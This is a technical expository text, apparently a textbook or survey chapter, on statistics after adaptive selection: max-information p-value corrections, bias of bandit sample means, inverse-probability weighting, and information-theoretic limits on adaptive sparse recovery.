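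A more careful proof would not remove this weakness. Suppose the data are equally likely to take any of a million values, and branch i's interval misses only on value i. With probability 0.05 the analyst picks the one branch whose interval misses on the actual data, and otherwise picks at random among the rest. The choice carries only 0.49 nats, but it raises the chance of a miss from one in a million to 5 per cent. As in the earlier example with squared waiting times, a revealing but rare choice adds little to the mutual information. Its log-ratio here is ln 50,000 ≈ 10.8 nats, but its weight is only 0.05.

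Bassily and colleagues construct a learning algorithm that occasionally overfits badly, even though its output reveals little about the sample on average. The correct label of every point is 1, and the algorithm nearly always outputs the function that is 1 everywhere. It also has a list of exponentially many sets, each covering at most half of all possible points. If the whole sample of m points falls inside a listed set, the algorithm outputs the function that is 1 only on that set, which fits the sample perfectly but is wrong on at least half of all possible points. This happens with probability between 1/m and 4/m. Such an output reveals about m bits, but it is rare enough that the average stays below a constant for every m. A guarantee based on mutual information alone therefore requires a sample size that grows in proportion to 1/δ to keep the failure probability below δ, whereas many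 standard guarantees require only growth like ln(1/δ).

### Max-information and corrected p-values

Dwork and colleagues introduced *max-information* to deal with this. In nats, it is the smallest k for which

P(D = x | T = i) ≤ e^k P(D = x) for every data set x and every branch i.

Mutual information averages the log-ratio of these probabilities, and max-information takes its largest value. In the example with a million values it is 10.8 nats instead of 0.49. Any event that would have probability γ under independence has probability at most e^k γ, so a small probability stays small in proportion. The *β-approximate* version allows an exception of total probability β, and the bound becomes e^k γ + β. (Maximal leakage, another measure of dependence, gives a similar product bound, as *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds via a Novel Class of Change of Measure* (2026) shows.)

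Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016), in *Max-Information, Differential Privacy, and Post-Selection Hypothesis Testing*, turned this into a correction for p-values. A p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a test statistic at least as extreme as the one observed. An analyst who picks the test in advance and rejects whenever the p-value is at most α makes a false discovery with probability at most α. If the analyst picks the test from the data, and the β-approximate max-information of that choice is at most k, the threshold has to fall to

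γ(α) = (α − β)e^(−k).

A false discovery occurs when the chosen null hypothesis is true and its p-value is at most γ(α). If the choice were independent of the data, a false discovery would have probability at most γ(α), so its actual probability is at most e^k γ(α) + β = α. The same argument works for confidence intervals reported with nominal miss probability γ(α).

For the 50 sample means, each measurement is equally likely to be the largest, so k = ln 50 and the threshold is 0.05/50 = 0.001. This is the Bonferroni correction, which divides α by the number of tests. The mutual information is also ln 50, but its additive bound exceeded 1 and so was uninformative. *Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024) describes a related method by Zrnic and Jordan that also shrinks the error level by a factor. It uses intervals at level (α − τ − ν)e^(−η), where η, τ and ν measure how far the selection is from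 one that ignores the data.

An analyst who knows only the mutual information needs a much stricter correction than one who knows the selection rule. Rogers and colleagues show that a choice with I nats of mutual information has β-approximate max-information at most k for β = (I + 0.37)/k, and they use this to improve on a correction implied by Russo and Zou's work. The table gives the threshold that keeps false discoveries at 5 per cent when the analyst knows only that the mutual information is at most one nat.

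| Known limit and method | Largest p-value that counts as a discovery |
|---|---|
| Max-information of 1 nat | 0.018 |
| Mutual information of 1 nat, full inequality for p and γ | 4 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Mutual information of 1 nat, Bassily and colleagues' simpler form | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Mutual information of 1 nat, Rogers and colleagues' conversion | 4 × 10⁻²⁶ |
| Mutual information of 1 nat, Russo and Zou | 10⁻¹⁷⁴ |

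The direct inequality improves on the conversion through max-information, but little further improvement is possible. The example with equally likely data values attains the second row when extended to about 26 billion values, so no correction based on mutual information alone can be more lenient than the one in that row.

Bounds on max-information require some limit on what the selector sees. If it sees only a message with r possible values, the β-approximate max-information is at most ln(r/β), whatever the distribution of the data. Differential privacy also gives a bound. Bounds that hold for every distribution of the data add up over successive steps, but Rogers and colleagues' bound for (ε, δ)-privacy with positive δ requires independent records, and an earlier answer can destroy that independence. They construct a short message followed by a private algorithm that together reveal the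 entire data set, so a step that relies on this bound has to come first.

### Splitting, conditioning and widening

Sample splitting requires no measure of information. The selector never sees the records used to compute the interval, so I(T; D) = 0, and the analyst can search the other records in any way without recording how. In the simulation, splitting makes the interval √2 times as wide (0.139 either side instead of 0.098) and lowers the chance of finding a real effect.

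Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026) point out in *Inference conditional on selection* that splitting fails when each candidate has only a single estimate, since setting that estimate aside removes all information about the candidate. If the estimates are normal with a known variance, the analyst can use *data thinning* instead. The analyst adds noise to a scaled copy of each estimate, uses the noisy copy to choose among the candidates, and computes the interval from the remainder, which is independent of the copy.

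If the analyst can write the selection rule down, *conditional inference* can use all the data for choosing. Suppose the rule reports the largest of several independent normal estimates with standard deviation 1. Given which branch won and the value of the runner-up, the winning estimate follows a normal distribution with the values below the runner-up removed, and the analyst uses that distribution to build the interval. If the winner is 3 and the runner-up is 0, the 95 per cent interval runs from 0.96 to 4.96, almost the same as the ordinary one. If the runner-up is 2.9, the interval runs from about −34 to 4.05, because, given that the branch won, a narrow win is nearly as likely for a very low true mean as for a moderate one. Neufeld and colleagues cite a proof that such intervals can have infinite expected width.

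Statisticians have derived conditional distributions for several standard procedures, including the lasso (a regression method that drops weak predictors) and, according to *Focused Information Criteria* (2026), selection by Akaike's information criterion. Each new rule needs its own derivation, and no derivation exists for a search that was not recorded.

Adding a small amount of noise from a known distribution to the selection, and then conditioning on the noisy choice, avoids extremely wide intervals. In simulations, *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (2026) found that this method chose considerably better winners than data splitting, with intervals of similar or shorter length. Neufeld and colleagues found much the same when they compared methods on regression trees, which divide observations into regions with similar outcomes. Data splitting sometimes left no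 observations in a region for computing the interval, so the interval had infinite length.

*Simultaneous intervals* are wide enough that, with probability 1 − α, they all cover their targets. The selection rule then doesn't matter, but the analyst has to list every branch the search could have reached. With 50 branches, the Bonferroni version extends 3.29 standard errors on either side of the estimate, or 0.165 in the simulation. It is wider than the split-sample interval for any list of more than about nine branches, but it lets the analyst use all the data to choose a branch. The distance on either side grows slowly with the number of branches, reaching about 5.45 standard errors for a million.

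These methods also differ in the coverage they guarantee. Simultaneous intervals, the leakage bound and the p-value correction all limit the error rate averaged over everything the analyst might have selected. Neufeld and colleagues simulated estimates with one true mean of 4 and the rest 0, and gave the largest estimate a 90 per cent Bonferroni interval. The interval covered the selected mean 98.3 per cent of the time overall, but only 81.1 per cent of the time when that mean was 0. They argue that an analyst who implements the winning policy needs coverage for that policy, which splitting and conditioning provide. They concede that this requirement can leave almost no power, in which case average coverage may be more realistic. *Valuing Winners* (2026) describes a compromise by Andrews and others, who condition on the winner but use a simultaneous interval to cap the length.

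## Estimating means when past results decide what is sampled

Noisy answers and corrected p-values protect an analyst who searches a finished data set. In a multi-armed bandit, the experimenter uses earlier draws to choose which arm to sample next, so past results affect which data are collected. An arm's sample average is then usually a biased estimate of its mean, even if nobody chose to report that arm because of its results.

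### A bias without a selection

The smallest case is the earlier example with two standard normal arms, where the experimenter draws once from each and then once more from whichever gave the higher value. The sample mean of arm 1 has a bias of −1/(4√π) ≈ −0.141, even if the reader decided before the experiment to look only at arm 1.

The selector T is always 1 here, so its mutual information I with the data is zero, and the bound σ√(2I) would imply zero bias. The proof does not apply because its sub-Gaussian condition must hold for both small positive and small negative λ, which forces the error to average zero. The error φ_1 − μ_1 averages −0.141, so no value of σ can satisfy the condition. The inequality holds if the error is measured from E[φ_1] instead of μ_1, but then it does not bound the gap between E[φ_1] and μ_1, which is the whole bias in this case.

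A better repair is to treat the mean of arm 1 after one draw and its mean after two draws as separate branches, as described earlier. The choice between them carries 0.193 nats of information, and their variances are 1 and 1/2. The bound for branches of different scales then gives √0.75 × √(2 × 0.193) ≈ 0.54. This bound is valid but nearly four times the true bias.

Shin and colleagues give an exact formula that holds for any sampling rule and any stopping rule. Let N_i be the number of draws from arm i, and assume that its expectation is finite and positive. Then

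E[φ_i] − μ_i = −Cov(φ_i, N_i)/E[N_i].

The experimenter commits to each draw before seeing its value, so the sum of the values from arm i, which is N_i φ_i, has expected value μ_i E[N_i]. Writing E[N_i φ_i] as the covariance of N_i and φ_i plus E[N_i]E[φ_i] and rearranging gives the formula. In the small case the covariance is 0.212 and E[N_1] is 1.5, which gives −0.141 again. If an arm tends to have more draws when its sample mean is high, its sample mean is too low on average.

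### Sampling, stopping and choosing

Each draw from the reported arm enters the reported mean with weight 1/N_T. If a higher value on one draw would lead to more draws from that arm, high values get smaller weights than low ones, and the mean comes out too low. If a higher value would make the experimenter stop sooner, or report that arm more often, high values get larger weights, and the mean comes out too high. Shin and colleagues give a general test that treats the weight as a function of any single draw from arm i, counting it as zero when the analyst reports another arm. The bias is positive or zero if the weight can only rise with the draw, and negative or zero if it can only fall.

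Nie and colleagues' theorem on negative bias covers the case where only the sampling adapts. For two arms, its one condition is that a higher average never makes an arm less likely to get the next draw. The bias is then strictly negative unless an arm's own results don't affect how many draws it gets.

The better arm can have the larger bias. Suppose two treatments succeed with probabilities μ_1 and μ_2, and the experimenter tries each once and then gives the third trial to the one that did better, or to treatment 1 after a tie. The biases are

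−½ μ_1(1 − μ_1)μ_2 for treatment 1 and −½ μ_2(1 − μ_2)(1 − μ_1) for treatment 2.

With success rates of 0.9 and 0.8, these are −0.036 and −0.008. (Nie and colleagues derive the formulas, but their text has this comparison the wrong way round.)

In their simulations the bias was often a sizeable fraction of a standard deviation. With five normal arms of standard deviation 1 and true means from 0.25 to 1, the bias after 40 draws was −0.37 under the greedy rule, which always samples the arm with the highest average so far. It was −0.35 under lil' UCB, which adds an allowance to each average that is larger for arms with few draws. After 100 draws, at least three of the five sample means were below their true values in 66 per cent of greedy runs and 74 per cent of lil' UCB runs. If each mean were independently as likely to be high as low, the figure would be 50 per cent. The bias can persist in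 longer experiments. With two arms and 1,000 draws, the greedy rule still had a bias of −0.20, because it can permanently stop sampling an arm whose early results are low.

Stopping biases estimates in the other direction. If someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads, the share of heads after N flips is 1/N. This share averages ln 2 ≈ 0.693, a bias of +0.193, even though there is only one coin to sample. With two arms, stopping can bias their means in opposite directions. Shin and colleagues simulated a test that samples two arms alternately and stops when the first is far enough ahead. The first arm's mean came out too high and the second's too low, whether or not the true means differed.

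Many algorithms combine all three effects. lil' UCB, an algorithm for finding the best arm, stops once one arm has received many more draws than all the others together, and reports that arm. Its sampling pushes the arm's mean down, while its stopping and choosing push it up. Shin and colleagues proved that the upward effects outweigh the downward one, so the reported mean is too high on average for any number of arms and any distributions with finite means. They call the title of Nie and colleagues' paper "unfortunately misleading for practitioners", because a company that deploys the winning arm may find it worse than the experiment suggested.

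### The price of adaptivity is a double logarithm

To bound the size of the error, we could extend the repair used in the smallest case and give each arm a separate branch for every possible number of draws. In an experiment with n rounds, this adds at most ln n nats to the information, or 13.8 for a million rounds. Most of that is unnecessary, because an average over 1,000 draws is nearly the same as an average over 1,001. It should be enough to know the number of draws to within a factor of two. There are about 20 doublings between one and a million, so this adds at most about ln 20 ≈ 3.0 nats. The information added because the sample size isn't known in advance therefore grows like ln ln n.

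The risk bound that Shin and colleagues proved has this double logarithm in it as a factor that multiplies the squared error, not as an extra term beside the information. If single draws from every arm are sub-Gaussian with parameter σ, then

E[(N_T/ln ln N_T)(φ_T − μ_T)²] ≤ 2C_b σ²(I(T; D) + 1.25), with C_b = 4e(1 + 1/ln ln b).

Here D is all the data collected, and every arm is certain to have been drawn at least b times, with b ≥ 3, by some time fixed in advance. After that time the experimenter may sample and stop by any rule. The analyst may choose any arm and any moment from the fixed time until sampling stops, such as the moment when that arm's average peaked.

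The proof avoids the centring problem by working with squared errors. The change of measure for the squared error needs only a bound on the exponential moment of the square, and that bound can hold even when the estimate is biased. Shin and colleagues show that, for an arm fixed in advance, (N_i/ln ln N_i)(φ_i − μ_i)² exceeds 2C_b σ²δ with probability at most 2e^(−δ) for every δ ≥ 1, however the experimenter samples and stops. This controls the exponential moment, and the information term then accounts for the choice of arm.

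A bound that covers every stopping rule must include the double logarithm. Suppose an experimenter takes some minimum number of draws from a normal arm, then continues until the sum of the draws exceeds its expected value by σ√(N ln ln N). The law of the iterated logarithm guarantees that this will eventually happen. N times the squared error is then at least σ² ln ln N, which the experimenter can make as large as they like by raising the minimum.

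The double logarithm is only 2.6 for a million draws, but the constants are large. For an arm fixed in advance, the right side is about 316σ² if the guaranteed number of draws is 3 and 45σ² if it is 100. Under a fixed sampling plan, the average of N times the squared error is exactly the variance. The theorem therefore establishes how the error grows with information and sample size, but its error bars would usually be too wide to report. For arms with heavier tails, which have only somewhat more than 2p finite moments for some p > 1, Shin and colleagues' bound replaces ln ln N with the larger factor ln N, and mutual information with a power-type divergence.

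The weight N_T inside the expectation also matters. To bound the plain average error, we have to know how often an arm ends up with very few draws. Suppose the experimenter draws once from a standard normal arm and abandons it if the value is more than 1.96 away from zero, but otherwise samples it forever. The expected number of draws grows without limit, yet in 5 per cent of experiments the estimate stays stuck at that first extreme value. Shin and colleagues therefore use an effective sample size n*, defined by 1/n* = E[ln ln N_T/N_T], and obtain

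E|φ_T − μ_T| ≤ σ√(2C_b(I(T; D) + 1.25)/n*).

The average of 1/(sample size) is large whenever small samples are at all likely. If we ignore the logarithms, the effective sample size in the example never exceeds 20.

### Weighting draws by their probability

If the experimenter randomises and records the probabilities, the analyst can remove the bias exactly. *Inverse-probability weighting* divides each value by the probability with which the rule sampled that arm in that round, given everything seen before. Over n rounds, the estimate for arm i is

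(1/n) Σ_t 1{arm i sampled in round t} Y_t/e_t(i),

where Y_t is the value drawn and e_t(i) the probability. Whatever the history, each term has conditional mean e_t(i) × μ_i/e_t(i) = μ_i. As Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments*, point out, the fixed divisor n is what makes this work. The ordinary sample mean divides by N_i, which depends on the values.

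In the smallest case, the arm with the lower first value has no chance of the extra draw, so weighting by probability requires a small change. The arm with the higher first value now gets the extra draw with probability 0.9, and the other arm gets it with probability 0.1. The sample mean of arm 1 then has a bias of −0.113 and a mean squared error of 0.75. The weighted estimate averages the first value with a second term, which is the extra value divided by its probability of being drawn, or zero if arm 1 gets no extra draw. This estimate is unbiased, but its mean squared error is 1.64. Ignoring the extra draw and reporting only the first value is also unbiased, and its mean squared error is 1, which is lower than that of the weighted estimate.

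Large samples reduce the variance but don't make the estimate normal. Hadad and colleagues simulated a trial with two identical arms that splits the first half of the rounds evenly and then assigns 90 per cent of the rest to the arm that is ahead. The second half contributes a variance of 0.56/n to arm 1's weighted estimate if arm 1 is ahead and 5/n if it is behind. The estimate's distribution is therefore a mixture of a narrow distribution and a wide one, and it still had visibly heavy tails with a million rounds. A confidence interval based on one average variance would be too wide in some experiments and too narrow in others.

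They subtract a running estimate of the arm's mean from each value before weighting and add it back afterwards, which keeps each term unbiased and usually reduces its variance. They also give the rounds unequal weights h_t, chosen from past data only. The variance of a round's term is roughly proportional to 1/e_t, so weights proportional to √e_t make every round contribute about equally to the total variance, and weights proportional to e_t minimize that total. These weights reintroduce a little bias, which vanishes in large samples. With suitable weights, the estimate divided by its own standard error approaches a standard normal distribution, so the usual interval becomes valid. *Off-Policy Evaluation via Adaptive Weighting with Data from Contextual Bandits* (2021) extends the idea to experiments where the assignment also depends on each person's characteristics.

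Both methods require that the chance of sampling an arm not fall too fast, and no weighting can recover the mean of an arm that the rule samples only a few times.

Inverse-probability weighting can be a poor choice for short experiments. Nie and colleagues compared corrections under a rule that samples the leading arm most of the time and a random arm in 10 per cent of rounds. With 8 to 40 draws in total, weighting had 2.4 to 4 times the squared error of the uncorrected sample mean. Taking a second draw each time and using only the second draws for estimation raised the error by 23 to 35 per cent for the same total number of draws. Their method, a maximum-likelihood estimate conditional on the sequence of sampled arms, lowered the error by 6 to 48 per cent and removed over 90 per cent of the bias. The method requires the exact sampling rule, a parametric model for the arms and some added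 noise in the selection.

### Adding noise to the sampling rule

Neel and Roth (2018), in *Mitigating Bias in Adaptive Data Gathering via Differential Privacy*, leave the estimate alone and change how the experimenter samples. Their rule compares the arms using noisy running averages, while the recorded values stay exact. If the whole sequence of sampled arms is ε-differentially private with respect to the values, and every value lies between 0 and 1, then

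|E[φ_i] − μ_i| ≤ (e^ε − 1)μ_i

for every arm fixed in advance. Changing one value can change the expected weight of that draw by a factor of at most e^ε, so high values can't get much less weight than low ones. For small ε the bias is at most about ε.

In a simulation with 20 arms, 500 rounds and ε = 0.05, an ordinary upper-confidence-bound rule had an average absolute bias of 0.0698. The private version had a bias of 0.00176, far below the guaranteed limit of 0.05. However, noise that strong also obscures which arms are good, and Neel and Roth say that the settings their theory recommends give useful rewards only in very long experiments. They therefore tried 5 arms, 100,000 rounds and ε = 400, which is so large that the guarantee is meaningless. The rewards were then comparable to those of the ordinary rule, and the bias still fell from 0.011 to 0.0015, which the theory does not explain.

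Privacy also protects hypothesis tests. Neel and Roth ran an adaptive rule on five arms whose values depended on five features, then took the arm with the most draws and tested a coefficient whose true value was zero. The p-value fell below 0.05 in 76 per cent of runs. If the rule is private and the rounds are independent, the max-information correction applies to any test chosen from the record of which arms the rule sampled. When ε = 1/√n and the permitted exception has probability 0.01, the max-information is at most 2.13 nats. Limiting the chance of rejecting a true null hypothesis to 5 per cent then requires a p-value threshold of 0.0048, regardless of the length of the experiment.

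### Sampling the noisier arm more often

So far adaptive sampling has only made estimation harder, because the rules were looking for arms with high means. A rule designed for estimation looks for arms with high variance. Suppose two arms have standard deviations 1 and 3, and the experimenter has N draws and wants the smallest total squared error over both means. An equal split gives

1/(N/2) + 9/(N/2) = 20/N.

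*Neyman allocation* divides the draws in proportion to the standard deviations, here 1 to 3, and gives

1/(N/4) + 9/(3N/4) = 16/N.

No fixed split does better, because the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that the total error times N is at least the square of the sum of the standard deviations. Dividing the draws in proportion to the variances, 1 to 9, puts too many where the variance is higher. Each mean then has an error of 10/N, and the total is back at 20/N.

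The experimenter usually has to learn the standard deviations from the data. Lin, Ham and Bojinov (2026), in *Benefits and Costs of Adaptive Sampling*, ask when this is worth the trouble. Their rule spends N_1 draws on a pilot that samples all K arms equally, estimates the standard deviations, and assigns each remaining draw at random with probabilities proportional to those estimates. To estimate a mean, they start from the pilot average and add an inverse-probability-weighted correction from the later draws. Let S be the sum of the true standard deviations and V the sum of the variances. For normal arms, the rule matches or beats an equal split exactly when

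β(1 + K/N_1) ≤ (K − 1)V/(S² − V),

where β is the expected ratio of two estimated standard deviations, each from a pilot sample of N_1/K draws, when the true values are equal. The factor β exceeds 1 because the estimates are noisy, and K/N_1 reflects the error of the pilot averages. For standard deviations 1 and 3, the right side is 10/6 ≈ 1.67. The left side is 2.09 for a pilot of 6 draws and 1.59 for a pilot of 8, so four draws per arm are enough.

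For a total of 100 draws, their formulas give these errors:

| Design | Total squared error |
|---|---|
| Equal split | 0.200 |
| Pilot of 6 draws | 0.224 |
| Pilot of 8 draws | 0.196 |
| Pilot of 24 draws | 0.176 |
| Pilot of 50 draws | 0.182 |
| Neyman allocation with known standard deviations | 0.160 |

With only two pilot draws per arm, the expected error is infinite because an estimated standard deviation can be close to zero, which makes the weights very large. A pilot of 50 draws is safe but leaves too few draws to reallocate.

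Part of the remaining gap comes from the weighting. For normal data, the pilot's sample variances are independent of its averages, as in the earlier example of filtering markers by variance. The number of draws is therefore uncorrelated with the sample mean, and the ordinary mean of all the draws is unbiased. With a pilot of 24 draws, the total squared error of the ordinary mean is about 0.165, close to the ideal. The ordinary mean would be biased for skewed data such as waiting times, where a high pilot average usually comes with a high variance, which leads to more draws.

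The gain depends on how much the arms' standard deviations differ. Lin and colleagues calculate that with four arms whose standard deviations are 1, 1, 1 and 5, a pilot of 12 draws is enough and the gain is at most 43 per cent. In their simulation of this case with 500 draws, a pilot of 8 gave more than twice the error of an equal split, while a pilot of 28 gave 32 per cent less error than an equal split. With standard deviations of 3, 3, 3 and 4, the pilot would need 260 draws, for a gain of at most 1.7 per cent.

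Lin and colleagues also consider an experimenter who wants good results during the experiment, and so counts regret (the reward lost by not always sampling the best arm) as well as estimation error. Under this combined measure, the best fixed allocation samples each inferior arm only on the order of N^(2/3) times and gives the remaining draws to the arm with the highest mean. An experimenter who has to find that arm from the data is again choosing arms because their averages are high.

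## Locating a hidden signal with measurements chosen one at a time

In the previous examples, adaptive sampling reduced the estimation error by at most a constant factor. It can help far more when the experimenter only wants to locate a signal, rather than estimate every mean or earn rewards along the way.

A vector x has n entries. One of them, at an unknown position J that is equally likely to be any of the n, holds a signal of size 1. Every entry also holds independent normal noise with variance σ²/n, so the squares of all the noise values add up to σ² on average. To take a measurement, a searcher chooses a vector v of length 1 and receives

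Y = v·x = v_J + W,

where v_J is the entry of v at the hidden position and W is normal with variance σ²/n. The noise belongs to x, so repeating a measurement returns the same number, and the searcher loses nothing by choosing each new vector at right angles to the earlier ones. This is the simplest case of *sparse recovery* (or compressed sensing), which reconstructs a vector with few large entries from far fewer measurements than it has entries. Its applications include medical imaging and genetic testing.

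### How knowledge of the position strengthens the signal

Here, each possible v is a branch with value v_J, and the earlier results select the branch. If the searcher knows nothing about J, E[v_J²] is the average of the squared entries of v, which is 1/n for every vector of length 1.

Let p_i be the searcher's current probability that J = i, and let b be the information gained so far, which is ln n minus the entropy of these probabilities. The expected squared signal is now Σ p_i v_i². If the searcher has narrowed J down to a known subset of ne^(−b) equally likely positions, a vector confined to that subset has

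E[v_J²] = e^b/n.

Each further ln 2 nats halves the subset and doubles the expected squared signal.

For sub-Gaussian values, the second moment grows only linearly with the information once the information is large. If v_J were normal with variance 1/n, 4 nats could raise its second moment to at most 13/n, whereas using 4 nats to narrow J to a subset raises it to 55/n. Locating J completely takes ln n ≈ 11.09 nats when n = 65,536. That much information could raise the second moment of a normal value to at most 30/n, but it raises E[v_J²] to 1, or 65,536/n.

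The difference comes from the tails. A vector with all its weight on one position usually picks up nothing, but with probability 1/n it picks up a signal 256 times its root-mean-square size, an event with a surprise of 11.09 nats. A normal variable exceeding 256 standard deviations would have a surprise of about 32,768 nats. As with the lottery ticket, the second-moment bound still holds with the correct sub-Gaussian parameter, but it is too loose by a factor of about 3,000 before the searcher has learned anything.

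The value e^b/n is not a general upper limit. Kamath and Price (2018), in *Adaptive Sparse Recovery with Limited Adaptivity*, give an example in which one position has probability 1/log₂ n and the others are equally likely. With n = 65,536, that position has probability 1/16 and b is only 0.46 nats. A vector with all its weight there has E[v_J²] = 1/16, about 2,600 times e^b/n. What does hold in general, by the change of measure, is

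E[v_J²] ≤ (b + ln 2)/ln n,

which has the same form as the earlier limit on rare events. A strong expected signal therefore requires little information. In this example it also provides little, because the measurement only tells the searcher whether J is the favoured position, which is worth at most 0.23 nats.

### Price and Woodruff's bound

Price and Woodruff (2012) proved in *Lower Bounds for Adaptive Sparse Recovery* that a searcher who has b nats of information about J can gain at most C(b + 1) more nats from the next measurement, where C depends only on the noise level σ.

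Their proof starts from the Gaussian channel formula,

I(J; Y) ≤ ½ ln(1 + nE[v_J²]/σ²).

The bound is an equality for a normal signal, and any other signal with the same second moment conveys less information. In the example with one favoured position and σ = 1, the bound is 4.16 nats, but the true value is at most 0.23. The bound is accurate only when the possible signals have similar sizes. Price and Woodruff therefore group the positions by their current probability. Group 0 contains the positions with np_i < 2, and group g, for g ≥ 1, contains those with np_i between 2^g and 2^(g+1).

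Let G be the group that contains J, and t_g the probability that G = g. Telling the searcher the group can only help, so

I(J; Y) ≤ H(G) + Σ_g t_g I(J; Y | G = g).

The entropy H(G) is small because b limits how much probability the high groups can hold. A position in group g is at least 2^g times as likely as it was at the start, so probability in that group contributes about g ln 2 nats to b. The average group number is therefore at most b/ln 2 + 1, and a non-negative whole number with average a has entropy at most 1 + ln(1 + a).

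Within group g, every position has conditional probability at most 2^(g+1)/(n t_g), so E[v_J² | G = g] is at most this value for any unit vector v. The channel formula then gives at most ½ ln(1 + 2^(g+1)/(t_g σ²)), which grows linearly with g. Averaging over the groups gives the bound C(b + 1). When σ = 1, the bound's leading term is b/2 and the remaining terms grow only like ln b.

Let B_m be the average information after m measurements. The bound is linear in b, so it can be averaged over all possible earlier results, which gives

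B_{m+1} + 1 ≤ (C + 1)(B_m + 1), and hence B_m + 1 ≤ (C + 1)^m.

Averaging this way would not work for an exponential bound, because a few lucky sequences of results might dominate the average. To find J with probability 2/3, the searcher needs a constant fraction of ln n nats of information, and therefore at least on the order of ln ln n measurements.

A non-adaptive searcher must choose every measurement vector while b is still 0. Each measurement yields at most ½ ln(1 + 1/σ²) nats, so the searcher needs on the order of ln n measurements. Price and Woodruff (2011), in *(1 + ε)-approximate Sparse Recovery*, applied the same channel argument to vectors with k large entries. They proved that non-adaptive recovery with a squared error within a factor 1 + ε of the best possible requires on the order of (k/ε) ln(n/k) measurements, which existing methods achieve.

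### Finding one position among 65,536

If σ = 1 and the searcher only ever knows that the signal is in some subset of equally likely positions, the next measurement adds at most ½ ln(1 + e^b) nats of information.

| Measurement | Nats known before it | n times the expected squared signal | Most nats it can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 1.4 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 2.2 | 0.58 |
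| 4 | 1.37 | 3.9 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 2.17 | 8.7 | 1.14 |
| 6 | 3.30 | 27 | 1.67 |
| 7 | 4.97 | 144 | 2.49 |
| 8 | 7.46 | 1,742 | 3.73 |

The total after eight measurements is 11.19 nats, just above the 11.09 required. A non-adaptive searcher gains at most 0.35 nats per measurement, so it needs at least 32 measurements. Squaring n, to about 4.3 billion, raises the non-adaptive minimum to 64 but the adaptive minimum only to 10.

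The advantage of adaptive measurement depends heavily on the noise. The lecture notes *CS 395T* (Price, Goble and Shen, 2016) use σ² = 1/100, for which even the first measurement can yield 2.3 nats. The same calculation for 65,536 positions then gives a minimum of four adaptive or five non-adaptive measurements.

Indyk, Price and Woodruff (2011), in *On the Power of Adaptivity in Sparse Recovery*, had already found an algorithm that needs only on the order of ln ln n measurements. Without noise, the searcher needs only two measurements, Σ x_i and Σ i·x_i, and the second divided by the first is J. With noise, rounding this ratio to the nearest whole number still gives J if the signal is larger than the total noise by a factor of order n, which is rare.

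When the signal is only D times the noise, the searcher divides the positions at random into about D blocks and treats each block as a single position. Random signs cancel much of the noise within each block. Two measurements then identify the block that contains J, and the searcher ignores the other blocks. Ignoring them divides the noise by about √D, so the ratio of signal to noise rises from D to D^(3/2), and the next division can use many more blocks. In the table, the information grows by a factor of about 1.5 per measurement once b is large, which corresponds to raising the ratio to the same power of 3/2 with one measurement instead of two.

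The algorithm requires a signal that starts out larger than the noise by a constant factor, and its basic version succeeds with probability at least 1/2. *On Low-Risk Heavy Hitters and Sparse Recovery Schemes* (2017) reduces the failure probability to one over a power of ln n, using the same number of measurements up to a constant factor.

### Fewer rounds and more signals

Waiting for every result before choosing the next measurement can be slow or impossible. In a data stream, for example, each round of measurements requires another pass over the data. With m_r measurements in round r, all chosen together, Price and Woodruff's argument multiplies B + 1 by at most Cm_r + 1 per round. For m measurements in R rounds, this leads to a lower bound of order

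R (ln n)^(1/R),

which the algorithm by Indyk and colleagues matches when there is one signal. If we ignore constants and put log₂ n = 16 in place of ln n, the formula gives 16 for one round, 8 for two and 7.6 for three. At this size, most of the saving comes from looking at the results once.

For k signals and a constant accuracy, the algorithm uses on the order of k ln ln(n/k) measurements when the number of rounds is unlimited. The known lower bound is only of order k + ln ln n, so there is still a gap. Kamath and Price nearly closed it for a constant number of rounds. They proved a lower bound of order k(ln(n/k))^(1/R) for moderate k, and gave an algorithm that comes within a factor of log* k. (This is the number of times one must take logarithms to bring k down to 1, and it is at most 5 for any k of practical size.)

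The proof for one signal does not extend directly to several, because information that reveals almost nothing about any one position can still strengthen the combined signal. Suppose each of the k signals lies in its own block, and the searcher learns whether the first signal's position has the same parity (odd or even) as each of the others. This takes k − 1 bits, less than one bit per signal. The searcher can then choose signs for the entries of v so that the signals add up to k or −k, instead of a typical total of about √k. This makes the squared signal k times as large. To allow for such cases, Kamath and Price had to add a term of order ln k per measurement to the information bound.

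### When earlier results do not help

Knowing more about J helps because the searcher can move weight from unlikely positions to likely ones. If every entry of v had magnitude at most 1/√n, v_J² could never exceed 1/n, whatever the searcher knew. Fourier measurements have entries of bounded size. Price and Woodruff cite a lower bound of order k ln(n/k)/ln ln n for them, so adaptivity can save at most a factor of about ln ln n. *Understanding the Kronecker Matrix-Vector Complexity of Linear Algebra* (2025) studies another restriction, in which every query vector must be a product of smaller vectors. The inner product of such a query with an unknown random vector of the same form is so small that noise hides it, even when the queries are adaptive.

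Limiting the answers can have the same effect as limiting the vectors. In *group testing*, a laboratory pools samples and learns only whether at least one is defective. Each test yields at most one bit, however the laboratory chooses the pool. Finding 10 defective samples among 1,000 requires 77.8 bits, the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible sets, so no procedure can guarantee success with fewer than 78 tests.

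*Information-Theoretic Bounds for Adaptive Sparse Recovery* (Aksoylar and Saligrama, 2014) used this argument to show that finding K defective items among N takes on the order of K ln(N/K) tests, whether or not the tests are adaptive. Random pools chosen in advance, each including every item with probability 1/K, achieve this order. The same is true of compressed sensing when the searcher receives only the sign of each measurement and the noise is low enough. Real-valued measurements are different because the information they carry can grow with the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio (*Recovery Guarantees for Posterior Sampling of One-Bit Compressed Sensing*, 2026). Aksoylar and Saligrama conjecture that adaptivity can improve the order only when there is a limit on total measurement power, which the searcher can then redirect.

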